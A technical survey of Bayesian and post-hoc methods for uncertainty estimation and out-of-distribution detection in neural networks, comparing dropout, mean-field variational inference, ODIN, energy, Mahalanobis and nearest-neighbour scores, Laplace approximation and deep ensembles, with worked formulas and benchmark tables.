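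Selection by uncertainty reduced the Gaussian process's error to about a third of its error under random selection. In networks with one hidden layer, selection by uncertainty led to a larger error than random selection, six times as large for the mean-field network and three times as large for dropout. The increase was smaller in deeper networks, but only dropout with three layers showed a clear improvement, of roughly 10%.

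The two methods failed in different ways. The examples form clusters at different distances from the average input. The mean-field network with one hidden layer kept sampling the outer clusters and never sampled those closest to the average, which lie in a sense between the others. This fits the first theorem. Dropout stayed uncertain about clusters it had already sampled heavily, so it requested more labels from them. One would expect this behaviour from Osband and colleagues' lemma, and here it occurred in a real data set without artificial copies.

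Foong and colleagues chose this data set because they had already seen approximate networks fail on it, and most of its variation lies along a single direction, which makes in-between points common. The table therefore shows how badly the methods can do, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do that badly.

#### Rewards that arrive later

Osband and colleagues describe another failure, in reinforcement learning, that would remain even if the variational family contained the true posterior. Suppose an agent moves from one state to a second without a reward, and its estimate of the second state's value has mean 10 and variance 4. The first state is worth exactly as much, so its value should be just as uncertain. The usual training method fits the estimate $X$ of the first value to the estimate $Y$ of the second by squared error, treating them as independent. If $X$ has mean $\mu$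 and variance $\sigma^2$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-Y)^2\big] = (\mu-10)^2 + \sigma^2 + 4$$

The minimum is at $\mu=10$ and $\sigma=0$, so the first state's value appears certain. Adding a KL term would keep $\sigma$ above zero, but at a level unrelated to the second state's uncertainty, which enters the loss only as the constant 4. Osband and colleagues concede that their lemma may show little more than that one should avoid the squared loss here, but add that most variational work in reinforcement learning uses this loss.

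### Whether depth or width makes independent weights sufficient

Farquhar, Smith and Gal argued in 2020 that the mean-field assumption becomes less restrictive as networks get deeper. Intuitively, stacking layers produces correlations that a single layer with independent weights lacks. Suppose a network multiplies its two inputs by fixed weights of 2, adds them, and multiplies the result by a random weight $v$ with mean 1 and variance 0.25. The overall effect of each input is $2v$, which has variance 1, and the two effects are perfectly correlated even though all the weights are independent.

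According to Foong and colleagues, the evidence for the claim came from accuracy on classification benchmarks such as ImageNet, and from the distance between normal distributions fitted to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples of the weights. Neither measures whether the predictions are uncertain in the same places as those of the exact posterior. The cold posterior effect is another reason for caution, since a network can predict better after moving away from its posterior. The third theorem supports a limited version of the claim, that depth makes suitable mean-field distributions available, but training did not select them in Foong and colleagues' low-dimensional regressions. Whether it does in large image networks remains open, because nobody can compute the exact posterior for them.

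Width pulls the other way, as a calculation for a linear network shows. Let $K$ hidden units connect a single input $x$ to the output:

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k u_k$$

All the weights have standard normal priors, and dividing by $\sqrt K$ keeps the prior variance of the slope at 1 for any width. For a wide network, exact inference therefore amounts to learning one slope with a standard normal prior, and the width makes almost no difference.

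Under a mean-field Gaussian, let $m_k$ and $n_k$ be the means of $v_k$ and $u_k$. Every mean $\mu$ adds at least $\mu^2/2$ to the KL term, so the average slope satisfies

$$\left|\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_k m_k n_k\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_k\frac{m_k^2+n_k^2}{2} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\sqrt K}$$

At the optimum, the KL term cannot exceed the improvement in fit over keeping the prior. If the label noise has variance 1, that improvement is at most $\frac12\sum_i (x_i^2+y_i^2)$, where $i$ runs over the training examples. This bound does not depend on the width $K$, so the average slope must go to zero as the network widens, for any training set.

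With ten examples in which $x$ and $y$ are both 1 or both −1, the limit is 10. At a width of 10,000 units, the mean-field slope is then at most 0.1, while the exact posterior mean is about 0.91. With 1,000 examples, a bound of 0.1 would require a hundred million units, so the bound is too loose to matter for a network of ordinary width trained on plenty of data. The argument also assumes that the units' average output is zero under the prior. ReLU units have a positive average, and a wide mean-field network of them can still learn some functions, such as multiples of $|x|$. Still, the calculation shows that widening a mean-field network can move the approximation further from the exact posterior, even though the model itself gets no worse.

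### A recent test with a gap in the data

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, ran the gap test on a dropout network with two hidden layers, to which the convexity theorem no longer applies. Each layer had 32 ReLU units, and the dropout rate was 0.15. They generated 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a wavy curve, with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3 but none between −0.5 and 0.5. For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network sampled with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

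Both reference methods gave higher uncertainty in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Dropout's variance was nearly constant over the whole range, and noisier labels raised it by about the same amount everywhere. A second test used a function of two input variables, with a circular hole in the training data. The dropout network was trained on 10,000 points and the Gaussian process on 500, so that both fitted the training region about equally well. Dropout's variance was again the same inside the hole as outside, although its errors inside were large.

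The expected shape did appear when Djupskås and colleagues pooled the predictions of dropout networks trained from different random seeds, because the networks agreed near the data and diverged in the gap. The pooled spread was even closer to the references when the networks used no dropout, as in a deep ensemble. In this example, the useful disagreement came from the separate training runs, and the random dropout masks partly obscured it. But pooling requires training several networks, and dropout's main attraction is that it needs only one.

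Djupskås and colleagues limit their conclusion to dropout as they implemented it, and say that rejecting the method entirely would take further experiments. They tuned the settings once and kept them fixed, so the results do not show how the variance would respond to other dropout rates or to a learned one. Their sampled Bayesian network also used tanh units where the dropout network used ReLU, so part of the difference between the two could come from the model. They advise checking dropout's variance on the problem at hand before interpreting it as epistemic uncertainty.

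## Post-hoc detectors and the reasons for comparing them

Someone who only wants to flag unfamiliar inputs may not need a distribution over weights. A post-hoc detector computes a score for each input from an already trained network and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. Setting the threshold requires only familiar data. For example, it can be the value that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. The score can come from the softmax probabilities, the logits, or the features, which are the outputs of the layer just before the logits.

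### Scores from probabilities and logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, $\max_c p_c$, which requires only the network. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, although they agreed that softmax values are poor measures of confidence. Their digit classifier gave images of random noise an average top probability of 91%, but it usually gave real digits a higher one, so the score separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described this baseline as hard to surpass.

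#### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, added two steps to the baseline and called the result ODIN. One step divides the logits $z_c$ by a temperature $\kappa$ before the softmax:

$$S(x;\kappa) = \max_c \frac{\exp(z_c/\kappa)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/\kappa)}$$

The temperature can be as high as 1,000. All the probabilities are then nearly equal, and the score for $C$ classes is approximately

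$$S(x;\kappa) \approx \frac{1}{C}\left(1+\frac{z_{\max}-\bar z}{\kappa}\right)$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit and $\bar z$ the average logit. A high temperature therefore ranks inputs by how far the top logit exceeds the average, whereas the ordinary softmax depends mostly on its lead over the closest competitors. For example, logits of (8, 4, −6) give a top probability of 0.982 and logits of (6, 0, 0) give 0.995. At a high temperature the order reverses, because the top logit exceeds the average by 6 in the first case and by only 4 in the second.

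The other step changes the input. It moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;\kappa)\big)$$

Liang and colleagues found that this perturbation tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. The detector then compares $S(\tilde x;\kappa)$ with the threshold. It needs a forward pass, a backward pass for the gradient and another forward pass. The classifier still labels the original image, so its predictions do not change.

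In one test, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped photographs from other classes as the unfamiliar images. However, Liang and colleagues chose $\kappa$ and $\varepsilon$ separately for each unfamiliar data set, using 1,000 of its images. They report in an appendix that the choice of tuning images hardly matters, but such images may not be available once a detector is deployed. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) therefore changes the search for $\varepsilon$ so that it uses no OOD data.

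#### Energy

The energy score replaces the softmax probability with the log-sum-exp of the logits, a smooth version of their maximum:

$$L(x) = \log\sum_c \exp(z_c)$$

The energy is $-L(x)$, so familiar inputs should have low energy. Some versions include a temperature, but the basic score requires only the network.

Compare the logits (10, 6, 6) and (4, 0, 0). The top logit leads the others by 4 in both cases, so both inputs get a top probability of 0.965. But $L$ is 10.04 for the first and 4.04 for the second. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged and raises $L$ by exactly that number. An identity makes the difference precise:

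$$L(x) = z_{\max} - \log p_{\max}$$

Energy combines the top probability with the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Whether that level helps has to be tested, because the usual training loss depends only on the differences between logits, so it does not directly reward a high level on familiar inputs.

### Distances between features

The Mahalanobis detector ignores the logits. It averages the features of the training examples in each class to get a mean $\mu_c$, and estimates a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features vary around these means. If $\phi(x)$ stands for the features of a new input, the score is the squared distance to the closest class mean:

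$$d(x) = \min_c\ \big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar features vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25 around their class means. A deviation of 2 in the first feature alone gives a score of $4/4=1$, while the same deviation in the second alone gives $4/0.25=16$. Besides the network, the detector needs the labelled training data, or at least the class means and covariance matrix calculated from it.

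The nearest-neighbour detector measures the ordinary distance to the $k$-th closest training example in feature space:

$$d_k(x) = \big\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_{(k)})\big\|$$

A nearest-neighbour detector needs no labels, but it has to store the features of the training set and search them for every new input. With 50,000 training images and 512 features each, the stored features take up about 100 megabytes.

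Nearest-neighbour distance can detect gaps within a class that distance to the class mean misses. If half of a class has a feature value of −3 and the other half a value of 3, the class mean is 0. An input at 0 then has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although the closest training example is 3 away.

Detectors that use feature distances can work where those that use probabilities fail. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on medical images, including those given to a classifier of surgical instruments. The classifier's top probability averaged 79% on familiar images that it labelled as graspers, but 94% on images of robotic instruments from an unfamiliar data set that it gave the same label. A confidence threshold would therefore tend to reject the familiar images before the unfamiliar ones. Feature-based detectors generally did better on the medical images,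 while detectors that used logits or probabilities did better on natural photographs.

### The last-layer Laplace approximation

Bayesian and post-hoc methods overlap. The last-layer Laplace approximation, for example, gives a trained network a distribution over the weights $w$ of its last layer without retraining it. All the earlier layers stay fixed.

Training with weight decay ends near a peak of the log posterior, at weights $\hat w$. Close to a peak, a parabola approximates any smooth function well, and the logarithm of a normal density is a parabola. The approximation therefore fits a normal distribution to the peak:

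$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}\big(\hat w,\ H^{-1}\big), \qquad H = -\nabla^2_w \log p(w \mid D)\big|_{w=\hat w}$$

The matrix $H$ measures how sharply the log posterior curves at the peak. For a classifier with two classes and a single logit $w^\top\phi(x)$, it is

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\,\phi_n\phi_n^\top$$

where $\lambda$ is the reciprocal of the prior variance, and $\phi_n$ and $p_n$ are the features and the predicted probability for training example $n$. The variance of the logit for a new input is then $\phi(x)^\top H^{-1}\phi(x)$.

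With one feature, $\lambda=1$, and 100 training examples that each have a feature value of 1 and a predicted probability of 0.9, $H$ is $1+100\times 0.09=10$. A new input with a feature value of 5 then has a logit variance of $25/10=2.5$. With 10,000 such examples, $H$ would be 901 and the variance about 0.03.

The method predicts by drawing last-layer weights from $q$ and averaging the resulting probabilities. As with dropout applied only before the last layer, the extra draws take little computation. The method needs a choice of $\lambda$ and the features of the training data to calculate $H$. Unlike Bayes by Backprop, it gets its variances from the curvature at the trained weights instead of learning them during training. Its main limitation is that it treats the features as certain. If a dog and a cat have the same features, each draw gives both the same prediction.

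### Why researchers compare them with the Bayesian methods

The practical advantages of these detectors make them natural alternatives to compare with Monte Carlo dropout and Bayes by Backprop. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund write that post-hoc detectors are appealing because they work on existing classifiers of nearly any design, need no retraining and leave classification accuracy unchanged. Most also need about one forward pass per input instead of $T$. Monte Carlo dropout can also be applied to an existing network if it already has dropout layers, but averaging the passes can change the predicted labels. Bayes by Backprop requires its own training run.

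The same benchmarks can also score all these methods, because AUROC requires only a number for each input. Gutbrod and colleagues include Monte Carlo dropout among their 24 post-hoc methods and rank it almost level with the maximum softmax probability.

Comparing the methods in one table can obscure that they measure different things. Feature detectors measure how far an input lies from the training examples, while mutual information measures how much the sampled networks disagree about its label. An aeroplane may have features unlike those of any cat or dog in the training set, yet every sampled network may classify it as a dog. An animal may lie close to several training examples, and so have a low distance score, but the sampled networks may still disagree about it because those examples' labels leave the boundary between two classes poorly determined. Mutual information achieves a high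 AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs only to the extent that the networks disagree more about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones.

### Exact inference and unfamiliar inputs

Bayesian OOD detection assumes that plausible networks agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, argue that even exact inference does not guarantee this. If they are right, a better approximation of the posterior might correct the failures of dropout and mean-field inference in gaps between data without making the assumption true.

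Their simplest example is a model with only two possible functions, which differ at every input. Once the data have ruled out one of them, even perfect inference gives zero epistemic uncertainty for every input, familiar or unfamiliar.

Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, so Henning and colleagues turn to Gaussian processes, which allow exact inference for infinitely wide networks. The posterior variance at a new input $x_*$ is

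$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - \sum_i \beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i)$$

Here $k$ is the covariance function, the $x_i$ are the training inputs and the factors $\beta_i$ depend on the data. The first term is the prior variance and the rest is the reduction due to the data.

#### Two priors compared

A common covariance function, the RBF kernel, depends only on distance:

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

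The Gaussian process has a prior variance of 1 everywhere, and each training point reduces the variance only nearby. With one training point, a length-scale $l$ of 1 and a noise variance of 0.02, the posterior variance is 0.02 at the point itself, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 3. A detector can therefore use high variance as a sign that no training data lie nearby.

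The covariance function of a wide ReLU network lacks this property. For one hidden layer, two input variables, and the prior settings that Henning and colleagues used, the prior variance works out as

$$k(x,x) = 1.5 + \frac{\|x\|^2}{4}$$

The network's prior variance is 1.5 at the origin, 3.5 at (2, 2) and 51.5 at (10, 10). Observations can only lower these values. If the training data form clusters around (−2, −2) and (2, 2), as in one of the experiments, the variance at the origin, midway between the clusters, can never exceed 1.5. The variance at (10, 10) can be much higher, largely because that point is far from the origin.

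Henning and colleagues compared the two priors on the clusters and on two concentric rings of points. On the rings, only the RBF kernel gave uncertainty that could reveal outliers in the centre and between the rings. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU networks of finite width gave results similar to those of the infinitely wide networks, so infinite width did not cause the failure. A network of 500 radial units, which respond to the distance from a centre and correspond to a prior similar to the RBF kernel, detected outliers in both places.

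This is compatible with Foong and colleagues' finding that exact inference was less certain between two clusters than near them. Exact inference can do better than the approximations in one gap without giving a general guarantee. Improving the posterior approximation and choosing a more suitable prior address different problems.

Henning and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cover only low-dimensional problems, and they judged the results from plots. The RBF kernel is not a ready solution for photographs, because the distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to what two pictures show. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) add in a longer follow-up, *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, that a prior suited to detection may hurt generalisation. For example, a model of atmospheric carbon dioxide with a built-in seasonal cycle should predict next year's values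 with some confidence, even though next year lies outside the training data. A prior that makes the model uncertain about every new date would detect the shift but prevent the model from making that forecast with any confidence.

Researchers have no agreed mathematical definition of an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, so nobody can prove that a detector works, whether it uses disagreement or distance.

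### Whether the scores answer the right question

Post-hoc detectors face a similar objection. Li and colleagues argue that a feature distance measures how unusual the features are and a softmax score measures how uncertain the label is, while the user wants to know whether the input came from a different source.

A classifier may never learn the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from its training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis detector separated the dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the training task had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats.

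To estimate how much of the problem lies in the features, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would have no unfamiliar images to train on. Even with the largest network they tried, this classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of new classes was more than 5 percentage points below perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate the same features better. Limiting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions improved its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for one unfamiliar data set were bad for others.

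Softmax and logit scores tend not to distinguish ambiguous familiar images well from unfamiliar ones. The AUROC was only about 0.6 when the familiar images were ImageNet photographs containing objects from several classes.

#### More data and less disagreement

Li and colleagues object to using epistemic uncertainty to avoid this confusion, because it shrinks as familiar data accumulate. They fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, the distribution over the weights contracted and detection worsened, approaching the ordinary network's performance. The same contraction reduced the logit variance from 2.5 to 0.03 in the one-feature example.

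The general argument is that with unlimited familiar data the posterior collapses to one setting of the weights, so epistemic uncertainty vanishes for every input, including unfamiliar ones. This holds when the data determine every weight, as in a linear last layer or in the model with two functions. It does not hold for a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, which stays uncertain away from the training inputs however many there are. Large networks may fall between these cases, and whether their uncertainty vanishes depends on the prior and the architecture.

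A score can be useful even if it measures the wrong quantity, as the maximum softmax probability often is. But this mismatch explains why such scores fail on particular kinds of input, and why a high AUROC on one benchmark does not guarantee a high AUROC on another.

### What else disagreement is good for

A distribution over weights has uses beyond OOD detection. In active learning, the most useful inputs to label are those whose labels would most reduce uncertainty about the weights, and mutual information estimates that reduction. A distance score can be misleading here because a photograph taken with the lens cap on is far from every training example, but labelling it would do little to improve an animal classifier. Uncertainty about the weights shrinks with more data, which is a fault in an OOD detector but desirable in active learning, because there is little to gain from labelling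 more of what the network has already learned.

Thompson sampling explores by drawing from a set of plausible networks, which a single distance score cannot provide. Maximum softmax, ODIN and energy scores also require a classifier, whereas sampling the weights gives a predictive spread for regression too.

A good posterior has these advantages, but the two approximations provide them unevenly, as Foong and colleagues' active-learning test and Riquelme and colleagues' decision problems showed. Still, a lower AUROC than a feature detector's would not by itself show that the sampled weights are useless for these other tasks.

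### Conditions of a fair comparison

To isolate the effect of sampling the weights, a comparison has to hold fixed the base network, its accuracy, the score, the number of passes and the tuning data.

Bayesian training changes more than a network's uncertainty estimates. A network trained with dropout learns different features from one trained without it, and this difference remains when dropout is switched off. A fair test therefore applies the post-hoc detectors to the dropout-trained network with dropout switched off or, for Bayes by Backprop, to the trained network with every weight set to its mean. Someone choosing between complete systems should also test the detectors on a well-trained ordinary network, in case Bayesian training produced a worse classifier.

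Accuracy affects AUROC even when the detector itself has not improved. Across 396 classifiers, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that the maximum softmax probability usually separated misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones no better than chance. Let $a$ be the accuracy, and $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ the AUROC for correctly and incorrectly classified familiar inputs against unfamiliar ones. The overall value is their weighted average:

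$$\mathrm{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

If $A_{\text{right}}$ is 0.9 and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is 0.5, raising the accuracy from 80% to 95% raises the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.88.

Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, show how hard it is to meet every condition at once. They computed each of four scores for both an ordinary network and a mean-field Bayesian one. For the scores based on logits, they averaged the logits over the sampled networks and then applied the same formula. Comparing methods on the same score is much more informative than comparing one method's mutual information with another's Mahalanobis distance. But with 500 training digits, the Bayesian network was 92.56% accurate and the ordinary one 84.20%. With the illustrative values above, that difference alone would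 add about 0.03 to the AUROC. With 5,000 digits, the accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, so those results are easier to interpret.

Raina and Schmah also drew 500 sets of weights for every Bayesian score. A system limited to ten passes may do worse, so a comparison should use the number of passes $T$ that the application allows, or show how the result changes with $T$. It should also include the computation needed for ODIN's backward pass and the nearest-neighbour search.

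Tuning data can give a detector an advantage that has nothing to do with its design. In its original tests, ODIN was tuned on images from the same data sets it had to detect. Gutbrod and colleagues tuned their methods on held-out parts of the benchmark's own unfamiliar data sets, and their best-performing detector, which combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers, learned its weights from both familiar and unfamiliar examples. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used a stricter design, tuning on six ImageNet classes and testing on six different classes and other data sets. All the methods in a comparison should have the same unfamiliar data for tuning, including for choosing the dropout rate or prior.

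## Measured performance under dataset shift and on out-of-distribution inputs

A trained network can be unreliable under dataset shift and on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Under dataset shift, the inputs change but still belong to the known classes, as when fog blurs a car's view of pedestrians. Each input still has a correct label, so researchers can check whether confidence falls along with accuracy. OOD inputs come from outside the known classes and have no correct label, so a test can only measure how well an uncertainty score separates them from familiar inputs. Deep ensembles have the best record under dataset shift. Results on OOD detection are less consistent, partly because studies often compare networks of different accuracy.

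### The 2019 benchmark of calibration under shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared seven ways of getting class probabilities from a network:

- the ordinary softmax
- temperature scaling, fitted on validation data
- Monte Carlo dropout throughout the network
- Monte Carlo dropout before the last layer only
- mean-field variational inference, in the style of Bayes by Backprop, for most or all layers
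- the same variational method for the last layer only
- a deep ensemble of ten networks

In the largest tests, which used photographs, Ovadia and colleagues trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. They then corrupted the test images in sixteen ways, such as Gaussian blur, at five strengths each, which gave 80 altered versions of each test set. For the dropout and variational networks, they averaged predictions over 128 random forward passes. They chose each method's settings by the best log-likelihood on held-out data, except on ImageNet, where they did not run this search.

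#### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble, proposed by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell in 2017, consists of ordinary networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. Its prediction is the average of their softmax outputs, and disagreement between the networks measures uncertainty, as disagreement between random passes does in Monte Carlo dropout and Bayes by Backprop. The method needs no variational distribution or dropout rate, but an ensemble of ten requires ten training runs, ten times the storage of a single network and ten passes per prediction.

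The usual explanation for the success of ensembles is that a large network can fit its training data in many ways. Separate training runs reach different solutions, whose predictions tend to agree near the data and diverge elsewhere, as they did in Djupskås and colleagues' gap test. Dropout masks and a mean-field Gaussian vary the weights only around one solution.

The Brier score makes the benefit of disagreement exact. It is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer,

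$$B(p) = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)^2$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. It ranges from 0 for a certain and correct prediction to 2 for a certain and wrong one. Unlike calibration error, it also penalises uninformative predictions. For an average $\bar p$ of $M$ predictions,

$$B(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} B(p_m) - V$$

where $V$ is the predictive variance across the members. The ensemble therefore improves on its average member by exactly the amount that the members disagree. Suppose one member predicts 99/1, another predicts 1/99, and the first class is correct. Their Brier scores are 0.0002 and 1.96, with a mean of 0.98. The variance is 0.48, so the averaged prediction scores 0.50.

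The identity also holds for dropout passes and sampled weights. But a single pass with random masks can be worse than a pass through an ordinary network, so disagreement between passes gives a net gain over the ordinary network only if it outweighs that loss.

#### Results on damaged photographs

The table gives median scores over the altered test sets. Lower is better throughout, and ECE is the expected calibration error.

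| Method | CIFAR-10, Brier | CIFAR-10, ECE | ImageNet, Brier | ImageNet, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 |
| Dropout, whole network | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 |
| Dropout, last layer | 0.416 | 0.136 | 0.723 | 0.071 |
| Variational, whole network | 0.363 | 0.064 | – | – |
| Variational, last layer | 0.431 | 0.135 | 0.766 | 0.106 |
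| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 |

The deep ensemble had the best Brier score on both collections. If its members were about as good as the ordinary network, the identity implies that their average disagreement was roughly 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on ImageNet. The ensemble's larger size does not seem to explain the gain, because single CIFAR-10 networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium or heavy damage. Five members gave most of the benefit, and dropout and variational inference also improved little beyond five passes.

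On CIFAR-10, dropout was as well calibrated as the ensemble at the median, but less well calibrated under heavier corruption. At the 75th percentile, dropout's calibration error was 0.174, close to temperature scaling's 0.180, while the ensemble's was 0.110.

Ovadia and colleagues conclude that dropout consistently beat temperature scaling and the last-layer methods, but their ImageNet figures support this only for calibration error. Dropout's Brier score on ImageNet was worse than the ordinary network's, so its probabilities were less informative even though they were better calibrated. Ovadia and colleagues did not search over settings on ImageNet, which may have contributed to the worse score.

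Restricting dropout to the last layer avoids nearly all the extra computation, but on CIFAR-10 it gave almost none of the benefit. The network's calibration error was slightly higher than that of an ordinary softmax network, and it was less uncertain about unfamiliar images than a network with dropout throughout.

Temperature scaling fits one parameter to validation data that resemble the training data, and the fitted value may be wrong once the data change. It worked well under mild corruption and much less well under heavy corruption. After temperature scaling, networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave the highest entropy to photographs of house numbers, but the method can also raise the entropy of familiar images, so this result does not establish that it separates familiar from unfamiliar images well.

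#### Variational inference on small and large problems

Variational inference had its best result on MNIST. It was the least accurate method on the ordinary test digits, but as the digits were rotated or moved sideways, its Brier score became the best by a wide margin. It was the least confident method overall and made the fewest highly confident mistakes. Most of the other methods were confident even about images of letters.

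This success did not carry over to larger problems. Ovadia and colleagues had to change the network to train the method on CIFAR-10. They gave random weights to only one layer in each residual branch, removed batch normalisation (a step that rescales the signals between layers) and used a different type of unit. The method's score of 0.363 reflects both the changed network and the different treatment of the weights. They found the method difficult to get working on ImageNet and on text networks, and the ImageNet table has no result for it.

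One test measured how well models predicted whether a user would click on an online advertisement, using a collection of 37 million advertisements. On the shifted data, variational inference had a Brier score of 0.512 at every quartile, slightly worse than the 0.5 of a model that always predicts a 50% chance of a click. The ordinary network's median score was 0.385.

Ovadia and colleagues warn that the ranking of methods on MNIST does not reflect their ranking on other datasets. This matters especially for Bayes by Backprop, because its original experiments and several later ones used MNIST.

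#### Advertisements, news and bacteria

Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift in the advertising data by replacing categorical features with random ones. The deep ensemble had the best Brier score until about 60% of these features were random, after which dropout scored better. Temperature scaling did slightly worse than no correction, with a median of 0.391.

They also trained a text network on ten newsgroup topics and tested it on ten other topics and on sentences from an unrelated collection. Only the ensemble was consistently more uncertain about the new topics. Both last-layer methods made more confident mistakes than the ordinary network.

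The last test mixed DNA sequences from ten known classes of bacteria with sequences from 60 unknown ones. The ensemble again did best, followed by dropout and then temperature scaling. But even for the ensemble, fewer than 65% of predictions made with at least 0.9 confidence were correct. Every prediction for an unknown class is wrong, so many unknown bacteria must have received high confidence.

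Ovadia and colleagues' comparison is the fairest of the studies here. Within each task, all the methods except the variational networks shared a basic design, and the study tuned every method's settings for the same objective. Ovadia and colleagues left out Mahalanobis distance and similar detectors because these rest on different assumptions, so their ranking does not show whether random weights or feature distances are better at spotting unfamiliar inputs.

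### Near-exact inference under corruption

In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to approximate the posterior of image networks much more closely than dropout or Bayes by Backprop does, with far more computation than is practical in ordinary applications. The sampled networks beat both standard training and deep ensembles on test data similar to the training data, but did surprisingly badly on corrupted data. This suggests that poor approximation of the posterior may not explain why dropout and Bayes by Backprop trail ensembles under dataset shift.

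Izmailov and colleagues later traced much of the problem to patterns that never vary in the training inputs. Suppose 100 pixels near the border are black (0) in every training image. The weights attached to them never affect an output during training, so their posterior is the same as their prior, say $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. In ordinary training, weight decay shrinks these weights to zero, so the signal a unit receives doesn't change if noise later raises all 100 pixels to 0.3. In a network drawn from the posterior, the same noise changes the signal by a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.3\times\sqrt{100}=3$.

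The Bayesian network's uncertainty about what those pixels mean is justified, but its prior allows them to matter a great deal, which they don't in most images. A better approximation of the posterior would therefore not necessarily make dropout or Bayes by Backprop more robust. Henning and colleagues found the same problem with priors and unfamiliar inputs.

Deep ensembles also came closer than standard variational inference to the Bayesian predictions obtained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, even though only variational inference explicitly approximates the posterior.

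### Dropout and calibration since the benchmark

Uncertainty rose only slightly on Müller and colleagues' tattoo images, which gives little reason to expect that dropout alone will track a shift. Dropout can also add little to a network that is already well calibrated. In a preprint on galaxy images, Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) replaced the usual logits with negative distances to a learned prototype for each class. This reduced the calibration error from 0.0095 to 0.0026, but combining it with Monte Carlo dropout gave 0.0033. All three values are small, perhaps partly because the images are easy. For five of the nine classes, the data set includes only galaxies on which at least 86% of volunteers agreed.

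### Bayes by Backprop with small training sets

The most favourable evidence for Bayes by Backprop in out-of-distribution detection comes from networks trained on small data sets. Raina and Schmah trained networks on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits and tested them on images of clothing, letters and two collections of handwritten characters. They also fine-tuned a residual network, pretrained on ImageNet, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested it on images of house numbers, CIFAR-100, scenes and textures.

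Besides entropy and the maximum logit, they tested nearest-neighbour distance, measured between logits instead of features, and proposed a version of it that takes classes into account:

$$d_k(x) + d_{k,c}(x) - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c'\neq c} d_{k,c'}(x)$$

Here $d_k(x)$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example overall, $d_{k,c'}(x)$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest example of class $c'$, and $c$ is the closest class. If an input is at distance 2 from the closest class and at an average distance of 10 from the others, the score is $2+2-10=-6$. If those distances are 5 and 6, the score is $5+5-6=4$. An input that is far from its closest class and not much farther from the rest therefore counts as unusual.

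The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four unfamiliar data sets.

| Score | Network | 500 digits | 1,000 digits | 5,000 digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | ordinary | 0.468 | 0.733 | 0.794 | 0.905 |
| | Bayesian | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.912 |
| Mutual information | Bayesian | 0.867 | 0.904 | 0.953 | 0.687 |
| Maximum logit | ordinary | 0.414 | 0.504 | 0.761 | 0.907 |
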